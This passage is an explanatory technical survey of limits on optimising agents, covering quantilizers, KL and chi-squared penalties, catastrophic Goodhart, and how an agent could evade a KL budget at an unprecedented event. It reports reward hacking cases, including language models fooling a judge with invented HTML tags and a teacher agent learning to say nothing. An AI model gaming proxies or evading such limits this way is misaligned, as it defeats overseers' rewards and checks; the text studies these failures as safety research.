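A third option is to limit how often the agent reaches each state, meaning a description of its situation. In the trading example, the human reaches the state "20 heavy sales in a row" one time in a million. If the agent may reach it at most 100 times as often, the chance of a crash is at most one in 10,000, whatever route the agent takes. The agent can still choose freely among trades that don't lead to unusual states.

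Quantilal control, an extension of quantilization to finite Markov decision processes, finds the best policy under a restriction of this kind. Each state has a visible reward R and a hidden penalty, which can be zero but never negative. The designers know only an upper limit, η, on the average penalty when the human is in control. If Z(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in state s, the agent maximises

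average R − η · maxₛ [Z_agent(s) / Z_human(s)]

The second term is the worst possible hidden cost, which occurs when all of the hidden cost comes from the state that the agent visits most often relative to the human. For example, if the human's average hidden cost is $500 an hour and the agent spends at most ten times as long in any state as the human does, the agent's average hidden cost is at most $5,000 an hour.

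This relies on a version of the cost-independence assumption, in which the penalty depends only on the current state and adds up over time. A crash caused by repeated selling satisfies the assumption only if the state includes the number of heavy sales so far. If the state includes only the latest trade, an agent that always sells heavily has a ratio of 2, and the restriction barely affects it.

A quantilizer that moves between states can't simply discard its low-scoring options, because it may have to pass through a poor state to reach a good one. Its best policy may also require random choices, whereas a maximiser always has a best policy that involves none. Even so, when the weight on later rewards shrinks geometrically, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising, because linear programming can find the best policy in polynomial time (computing time grows no faster than a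 fixed power of the problem's size).

The result is less helpful when the state has to contain a lot of history. For example, a count of how many of 20 hours had heavy sales has 21 possible values, but a record of which hours they were has over a million. The algorithm also requires a model, given in advance, of how actions lead from one state to another, so it does not cover an agent that has to learn this as it acts.

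### Quantilizing when some of the rewards are false

The agent's own reward signal may be wrong in certain states, as when a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves that if any kind of error is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss possible. An agent needs some assumption about the errors to do better, and the paper analyses a quantilizer under four:

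- At most a fraction f of the states have a false reward.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never become trapped.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. With true rewards between 0 and 1, at most half of the states have a reward below 0.5, at most 90% have a reward below 0.9, and so on.

The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward was at least δ, goes there and stays. At least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward that high, so the chance of picking a false one is at most f/(1 − δ). The expected true reward is therefore at least

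δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is highest, at (1 − √f)², when δ = 1 − √f. Compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, the agent loses at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states have false rewards, and at most about 0.53 if 10% do. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose nearly everything, because the highest observed reward may be false.

The base distribution here is a uniform choice among states, which has nothing to do with human behaviour. The agent is protected because good states greatly outnumber false ones. The assumptions are also very generous. The paper concedes that agents can rarely stay wherever they like outside toy problems, and an agent that has to visit every state once would crash the market before learning that doing so is bad.

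The general version of the agent, meant for more realistic environments, has to choose among policies, and a random choice among high-scoring policies can fail. If a single false state gives a very high reward and can be reached by thousands of routes, nearly all the high-scoring policies may lead to it. The agent therefore chooses among policies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states, giving more weight to those that draw on more states. Its guarantee becomes weak if it spends much of its time travelling between rewards, and the paper describes the procedure as unsuitable for practical use. The problem of many routes to one false state can also affect quantilizers over whole policies, which avoid that state only if the base distribution rarely leads there.

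In a small simulation on 25 tiles, one tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.01, compared with 0.77 for a quantilizer with δ = 0.8, the value the theory recommends. With one goal tile, the same quantilizer averaged 0.05. High rewards were then too rare for the theorem to apply, but an even choice between the two tiles with rewards above 0.8 should still give about 0.45, and the experiment does not show why the average was so much lower.

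### Penalising unusual state visits during training

Designers can penalise departure from the base policy instead of setting a strict cap. *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to the agent's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, usually with less weight on later steps.

The paper first defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate positively with true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But an agent trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the motorway's entrance ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, while drivers on the ramps stayed stuck there.

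*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also uses this definition, which gives a clear test but is narrower than the ordinary meaning of reward hacking. An agent that cheats in a way its designers would reject doesn't count as hacking if it still does better than a poor base policy.

If r is the correlation, and gains over the base policy are in standard deviations under that policy, the paper proves that

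true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Each state and action has a ratio, the agent's share of time there divided by the base policy's share, and χ² is the average of these ratios over what the agent does, minus 1. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r², then bounds how far a change in behaviour can shift the remainder's average.

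For a q-quantilizer, χ² is at most 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.9 with true utility, and the agent can visit states in any proportions it likes. Keeping the best fifth of the base policy's visits, by proxy score, then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59 standard deviations. The guarantee falls to 0.50 for the best tenth and almost nothing for the best 4%, and for the best 1% the formula allows a loss of 1.9 standard deviations. These figures depend on knowing the true correlation, and rare disasters can make the correlation in a sample badly misleading.

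Chi-squared divergence is also much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare actions that become more common. Raising the chance of a crash from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence, but gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.0. That is higher than the 0.64 from raising the chance of buying a share each day from 50% to 90%.

The paper also proves that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a true gain over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar to it action by action, but over time it led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

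An agent's occupancy measure is hard to calculate directly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. The higher the probability the network assigns to a state and action having come from the agent, the larger the penalty. In four simulated environments, they compared this method with the usual KL penalty on action probabilities. In the table, 0% is the base policy's true reward and 100% is the true reward reached by training on it directly.

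| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic policy | Ignores political costs | 1% | 11% |
| Insulin dosing | Puts too much weight on the cost of insulin | −3% | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all the plants look watered | 18% | 124% |

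Without a penalty, true reward fell well below the base policy's in all four. The 124% figure means that training on the true reward did not find the best policy for watering tomatoes. The insulin result is strong evidence that it matters which quantity designers penalise, because both methods started from the same base policy and proxy. But each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which designers couldn't identify without measuring true reward. The occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess at the right strength should matter less.

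The results also depended on what the occupancy measure included. In the traffic simulation, the chi-squared penalty achieved only 7% of the possible improvement when it applied to unusual states but not unusual actions.

### What has been tried on language models

Limits on single answers from language models already commonly apply to the whole sequence. In best-of-n selection, for example, the cap of n covers a complete answer, however many tokens it contains. If a system instead chose the best of 100 options for each token, the limit for a 500-token answer would be 100⁵⁰⁰.

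*Correlated Proxies* also includes a language-model experiment. A large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. The initial model had a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while training with the KL penalty gave 16.8 and with the chi-squared penalty 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The experiment also can't show whether limiting state visits is better than limiting actions, because the two are the same when each episode consists of one prompt and one answer.

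*Correlated Proxies* predicts that its method will matter for agents that run commands, read the results and continue for hundreds of steps, but does not test it on them. The work on false reward signals and Carey's experiments used only simple games and simulations, and the proposal for quantilal control is purely mathematical.

Limiting state visits for a language-model agent requires first deciding what counts as a state. If a state is the full transcript of everything the agent has read and written, each state can be reached in only one way. The ratio for a transcript is then the product of the ratios for all its steps, so the method again limits whole sequences. A shorter description, such as which files the agent has changed and which accounts it can use, would avoid this, but it would miss any harm that depends on details it omits.

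## Penalising departure from a model of human behaviour

Developers mostly restrict language models during training with a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The starting point is often a version of the model that has learned to imitate example answers, so it serves as the model of human behaviour. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

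### The objective and its solution

The agent chooses its action probabilities P to maximise

Σ P(a) · U(a) − β · KL(P‖B)

where U is the proxy score, B is the base distribution, and β is a positive coefficient that the designers choose. Without the second term, the agent would be a maximiser.

At the best P, the agent can gain nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another, so a small increase in P(a) must be worth the same for every action. Differentiating the objective gives the value of such an increase:

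U(a) − β · (ln [P(a)/B(a)] + 1)

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for P(a), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

P(a) = B(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of B(a) · exp(U(a)/β) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the base distribution and multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

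Applied to Wahi's five outputs, where the proxy overrates the rare outputs D and E, the formula gives these results:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of output E | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 3% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.15 | 1.27 | 7% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 11% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 2.66 | 33% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 4.71 | 89% | 0.99 | 0.14 |

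The true score peaks at about 0.67, well below the 0.79 that a quantilizer achieved at a KL divergence of 1.61 nats. No other method gets a higher average proxy score for the same KL divergence, but that is a drawback here because the extra score comes from outputs the proxy overrates.

### What the coefficient does

The coefficient β sets how much extra score justifies a given departure from the base distribution. Each additional β of score multiplies an action's odds relative to any other action by e, or about 2.7. An action that is a million times rarer than another under the base distribution therefore becomes equally likely if it scores about 13.8β more.

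In the trading example, β is an amount of money. The crash plans earn $50 million each, so with β at $3.6 million the agent crashes the market about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 lowers the chance of a crash to one in 300,000, and β must be about $42 million to match that. But the profits of ordinary plans have a standard deviation of only $50,000, so a β that large makes the agent almost indifferent between them. Choosing among them would raise expected profit by about $60, whereas the quantilizer earns $58,000.

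Limiting the score helps a great deal, because if all scores lie within a range of width R, the solution can multiply an action's probability by at most exp(R/β). If the firm counts no more than $150,000 of profit from any plan and sets β to $50,000, the agent earns about $50,000 a plan and causes a crash about once in 82,000 plans. A quantilizer with the same chance of a crash would earn about $93,000 a plan.

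*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty in training a language model. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed a fixed KL penalty. When the researchers raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They switched to a KL budget, which caps the agent's total KL divergence over an episode. The agent can't exceed the budget however high the reward, but it can still use the whole budget on a harmful strategy.

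### Reading the solution as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior, exp(U/β) acts as the strength of the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two replies, one with a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other with a 30% chance. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, the trained model gives the first reply 75% of the time. Bayes' rule assigns the first reply the same probability after someone learns that the reply was inoffensive. With β at 0.5, this evidence counts twice, and the model gives the first reply 90% of the time. With β at 0.1, it counts ten times, and the odds of the first reply rise to about 59,000 to 1. Most rewards aren't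 logarithms of probabilities, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the general case a generalised Bayes update.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective even if the reward is perfect. A pure maximiser would always produce the single best text, whereas a posterior keeps some of the prior's variety. They also use the reading to distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to train the model to match it. Other methods train a model to match a target distribution without maximising a reward, and they say that one such method gets comparable results. They conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds more because it matches a distribution than because it maximises reward.

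The Bayesian reading makes the penalty easier to justify but doesn't make the evidence more reliable. With β at $1 million, the trading agent treats a crash plan's profit as 50 nats of evidence in its favour, which outweighs the 13.8 nats against it in the prior. The reading also gives little help with choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

Real training only approximates the solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that the exact result only suggests what happens in practice, because Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had little more effect than early stopping.

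### What an average allows and a cap forbids

A quantilizer multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q, so its KL divergence from the model of human behaviour is at most ln(1/q). Keeping KL divergence below ln(1/q) doesn't guarantee the same limit on each action, because KL divergence is an average over actions.

Suppose the trading agent copies the human except that it chooses crash plans 1% of the time instead of once in a million times. Its KL divergence is

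0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats would have a q of about 0.92, and could raise the chance of a crash from 1 in a million to at most 1.09 in a million. Its expected crash damage would be at most $10,900 a plan, compared with $100 million for the agent above.

An agent with a KL budget of 0.082 nats would also have a strong reason to use it on crash plans. Choosing them 1% of the time adds about $500,000 to expected profit, while using the same budget to favour the better ordinary plans would add about $20,000.

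A more cautious human model helps little. If it gave crash plans a probability of one in a trillion, the penalty for choosing them 1% of the time would still be only 0.22 nats. Making the disaster a million times rarer in the base distribution less than triples the penalty for causing it, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities. The same change would make a quantilizer's limit on the probability of disaster a million times stricter.

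A KL limit rules out actions that have exactly zero probability under the base model. But language models usually give every token some probability, even though the probability of a whole text can be extremely small (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a less dramatic way for a model to change its behaviour with only a small KL penalty. In the paper, a model is rewarded when its answer agrees with the majority of its own sampled answers. It can earn this reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Changing its reasoning as well would add to the penalty at every token, so the change with the smallest penalty is to leave the reasoning mostly alone and alter the few tokens that state the answer.

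*ARMOR* (2026) notes that the penalty mainly discourages a model from producing unlikely outputs, and does much less to stop it abandoning likely ones. A model that drops half of the base distribution and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, even if it has lost half of its ways of solving a problem. Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula would make the divergence infinite. *ARMOR* also reports that raising the coefficient to 1.0 in its tests penalised all changes alike, including useful ones.

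### Catastrophic Goodhart

How badly a KL limit can fail depends on the tails of the proxy's error. Kwa and colleagues proved theorems about KL penalties as well as about agents that keep only plans above a score threshold. They showed that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution.

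The proof moves a small amount of probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose that scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, as the heavy-tailed error did earlier, and that true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In each row of the table, the agent copies the base distribution except that it produces scores above the given level more often.

| Score level | Base share above it | Agent's share above it | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain in true utility |
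|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 0.008 |

The gain in average score stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A second theorem shows that if true utility is light-tailed, its average must return to the base level as the divergence vanishes. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of a very high proxy score and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". The same method fails for light-tailed scores, because extreme scores are so rare that making them common enough to matter requires a substantial KL divergence.

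Another theorem extends the result from distributions of scores to language models that write one token at a time. It applies because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

In the table, the agent wastes its effort but does little harm, because very bad outcomes on a bell curve are as rare as very good ones. The trading firm lacks this protection because its losses from a crash are extreme.

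The penalty works much better if true utility and error are independent and both light-tailed. The factor exp(U/β) then splits into one factor for true utility and another for error, so at any β the agent selects for true utility as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true utility grows without limit as β falls towards zero, if true utility has no upper limit. With heavy-tailed error, Z is infinite for every positive β, so the objective has no maximum and the solution formula doesn't apply.

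These theorems show which policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which might still allow true utility to rise. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target, because the agent could then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme while its other answers got worse.

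### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base distribution. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a statistic that should settle at a steady value if the tail is heavy.

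The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the distribution could still have been either light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

Random samples contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13.4 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. An agent could gain far more reward for the same KL divergence by favouring ordinary high-scoring texts.

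This is moderately good evidence that these two models don't allow catastrophic Goodhart. A stronger search could overturn this conclusion, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and the researchers tried only a tiny fraction. A new source of reward could also have heavier tails, and Kwa and colleagues give the example of trading profits, which are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would make the tail harmless in the formal sense, but the agent would then have no incentive to consider very large gains or losses.

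Showing that error is light-tailed also doesn't show that it is independent of true utility. If error were both light-tailed and independent, over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true utility are related, although OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails.

The paper gives an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true utility, but is present only when true utility lies between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with a large positive error. The paper gives the limit of expected true utility as 0, but it should be 1, because the highest scores come from the top of that range. Further optimisation still stops helping, even though the tails are light. Anyone who wants to rely on a KL penalty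 therefore needs to measure how the error varies with true utility, as well as how heavy its tail is.

### Total variation distance

Some other measures of departure from the base distribution are worse, such as total variation distance, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit this distance, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are those that maximise the expected proxy score, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

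Moving 1% of probability counts the same against the limit whichever action receives it. The agent therefore takes probability from its worst-scoring actions and gives all of it to the best. With a limit of 0.01, the trading agent would choose crash plans 1% of the time, whether the human chose them once in a million times or never.

Wahi's example also shows the difference. With a limit of 0.2, the agent moves 20 percentage points of probability from output A to E, while the probability of C, the best output, doesn't change. The proxy score rises from 0.30 to 0.50, but the true score rises only from 0.31 to 0.33. With a KL penalty and β set to 1, the true score reaches 0.41, because the agent raises the probability of every output that scores reasonably well.

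### Where developers still use KL penalties

KL penalties remain common in 2026 but are no longer universal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as typical when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) says that many practical algorithms include them. Practice varies more for reasoning models, which developers train on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the final answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that recent work has generally dropped the penalty for such tasks so that models can move further from their starting point. They cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but say that the developers of Kimi kept the penalty to make training more stable.

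Where researchers keep the penalty, they often make it weak. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to search a database of linked facts, uses 0.03. For a reward between 0 and 1, the solution with β at 0.03 could make an output up to about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as likely as before. Training may stop long before it reaches that solution, so the figure doesn't measure how far these agents moved. But a coefficient this small offers little protection against a rare, high-scoring disaster. The base model in *Clearing the FoG* had also learned from examples produced by another AI system, Kimi-K2, so penalising departure from that base model keeps the agent close to human behaviour only indirectly. Both were small research projects that trained on four graphics processors, so they are weak evidence of the largest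 companies' methods.

Even a weak penalty can affect which solutions a model keeps. Under the formula, two strategies with equal rewards keep their original proportions however small β is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that in its mathematical model of training, removing the penalty makes the agent abandon all valid strategies except those that were most likely at the start.

### Penalising steep gradients instead

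Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises the agent for settling on parameters where a small change would sharply change its reward. They argue that this sensitivity often reflects errors in the proxy. If two answers mean nearly the same thing, their true quality should be similar, so a large difference between their proxy scores suggests that at least one score is wrong. For example, a language model used as a judge might reward a wrong answer because of its unusual formatting.

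In place of the KL term, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, the list of rates at which expected reward changes with each parameter. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample answers and calculate the gradient of the expected proxy reward.
2. Shift the parameters slightly along that gradient and calculate it again, using the same answers.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to estimate how the gradient's length is changing.
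4. Update the original parameters to raise the reward while keeping the gradient short.

In one set-up, the extra calculation increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The researchers tested the method on small models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The table's first row gives the share of answers that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

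| Source of reward | Parameters | No restriction | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Program that checks answers | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program that checks answers | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

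When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one, which helps to explain why developers have dropped it for such tasks. When a language model judged the answers, dropping the penalty was disastrous for the larger model, whose accuracy had been 37.5% before training. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

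Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the evidence is limited. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters. In the first row, the judge also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the evaluation would miss any bias in the judge. The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a wrong answer if many similar answers get the same high score.

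That weakness matters most for rare disasters. If many variants of a crash plan all earn about $50 million, small changes to the agent barely affect its profit, so the gradient penalty does not discourage those plans. Gradient regularisation also doesn't limit how far the agent may depart from human behaviour. It may keep a proxy accurate for longer on ordinary tasks, but a designer who fears a one-in-a-million plan would still need to cap that plan's probability.

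## Guarding against situations the human model has never seen

In practice, the limits described so far usually tie the agent to a learned model of the human, not to the human. A good model may be an adequate substitute in familiar situations. In a situation unlike anything in its training data, the model has to give some probability to many actions, including ones the human would never take, and an agent searching for a high score can pick one of those. Cohen and colleagues conclude in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit gives little protection against this problem.

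### Close to the imitator but far from the human

Training a human model, or imitator, makes KL(human‖imitator) small, and a KL limit on the agent makes KL(agent‖imitator) small. It would be natural to conclude that the agent must be close to the human, but this doesn't follow. Suppose there is an action the human never takes, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

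KL(human‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 and KL(agent‖imitator) = 0

KL(agent‖human) = ∞

The same thing happens if the imitator's probability is not 1% but any other positive number, however small. Training penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out something the human then does, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something the human never does. A well-trained imitator therefore tends to give some probability to actions the human may never take. An agent that copied the imitator with the 1% probability would take the forbidden action 1% of the time, and an agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could take it every time.

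### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

A Bayesian imitator keeps many models of the human, each with a weight. Whenever the human acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Cohen and colleagues study an extreme version called Solomonoff induction, which includes every model that a computer program can express. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler models start with more weight.

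Suppose such an imitator has learned from ten years of a careful trader's records, and the stock exchange then closes in the middle of the day for the first time. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the trader. Write a modified program that makes the same predictions until the exchange closes, and from then on predicts that the trader will do whatever maximises profit.
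2. The modified program needs extra code to recognise the closure and find the most profitable actions. If this takes Δ bits, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. The exchange had never closed before, so both programs made identical predictions for ten years, and the evidence has not changed the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true of every program the imitator started with, so at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its total weight now predicts that the trader will maximise profit.
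5. An agent that maximises profit with certainty therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator gives this behaviour a probability of at least about one in a billion, so an agent that adopts it diverges from the imitator by at most 20.8 nats, however careful the trader was during those ten years. This limit also covers everything the agent does afterwards, because the modified programs predict that the trader will keep maximising profit indefinitely.

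Because KL divergence is an average, a smaller budget still leaves a large risk. With 4.6 nats, the agent could adopt the policy about a quarter of the time. An agent with a lifetime budget can also save all of it by copying the imitator until a suitable event occurs, and then use it all at once.

### The terms of the theorem

The formal result says that for any target v below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy exceeds the target and has a KL divergence from the imitator of less than

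[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ)] · ln 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. (The published theorem divides by ln 2, but its proof supports the tighter bound given here.) The four terms are:

- d, the length of some fixed code for searching through policies, applying Bayes' rule and switching behaviour. It doesn't depend on the event, the utility function or how long the agent runs.
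- K(U), the complexity of the utility function. This is small if utility is just the sum of the rewards.
- K(E), the complexity of the unprecedented event. "The exchange has closed" takes less code to recognise than a particular combination of fifty prices.
- K(v·ξ), the complexity of the target multiplied by ξ, the probability the Bayesian model gave to the history so far. The search needs this number to know when it has found a good enough policy.

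The last term is small even though the probability of a long history is tiny, because v can be chosen to make the product a simple number. Even if the history has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), specifying a power of two of that size takes only about 30 bits, and a few more bits bring the target close to the maximum.

A designer can't use the theorem to work out which budget is safe. Program lengths depend on the programming language, nobody has calculated d, and the formula gives only an upper limit on the budget a harmful policy needs, so such a policy might need less. The theorem also doesn't show that near-maximal utility is harmful. Cohen and colleagues rely on the arguments about omitted goods and power-seeking for that claim.

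### Why more data raises the threshold so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem gives no grounds for allowing the agent a larger budget as data grows, even though more data should make the imitator more accurate. Data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that the imitator has never seen. Once an exchange has closed a few times, for example, the imitator has examples of what the trader does, and the agent has to wait for a stranger event.

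Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. The proof uses events of the form "this is step number T", which are always unprecedented when they happen. Some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, are easy to describe, so a simple unprecedented event always lies somewhere in the future.

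That event may be so far in the future that the agent will never reach it, which makes the result less alarming. But the threshold rises slowly even for events happening now. Specifying the current step takes at most about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T bits, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, this is about 29 bits after a million steps and 50 bits after a trillion, so a million times as much experience raises this limit by only about 15 nats.

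Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real imitator has a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, which also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

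With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget trying to establish the same pattern and succeeded only some of the time.

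GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the agent named first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

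With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the model of them. Their doubt is plausible, but they didn't measure how often such silence occurs in the training data, and transcripts with missing lines could make it more common than they think.

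The experiment does not test one step of the argument, that near-optimal policies are simple *because* they are optimal. Silence is simple for other reasons, and it happened to score well. The conversations also contained no deliberately unprecedented event, so the experiment is better evidence that agents exploit an imitator's readiness to continue simple patterns than that novel events give them the chance to do so. Cohen and colleagues did only seven training runs, and they discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. They acknowledge that the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

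### Total divergence and divergence per token

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the change halved the average divergence per token, which might be expected to make the agents more human-like. An agent with 20 nats for 512 tokens has the same average per token as one with 10 nats for 256 tokens, about 0.04 nats, but its larger total allows a change of behaviour that the smaller total doesn't.

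They therefore advise developers to think about total divergence. Under a limit of 0.04 nats per token, which sounds strict, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens could accumulate 4,000 nats, far more than it needs to switch permanently to a simple, harmful policy.

A fixed penalty coefficient has a similar weakness, because a coefficient that prevents the switch in a short conversation can allow it in a long one. Suppose the coefficient is 0.05 and the switch adds 20 nats, which gives a one-time penalty of 1 point of reward. If the new behaviour gains an extra 0.02 points on every later reply, the total gain exceeds the penalty after more than 50 replies.

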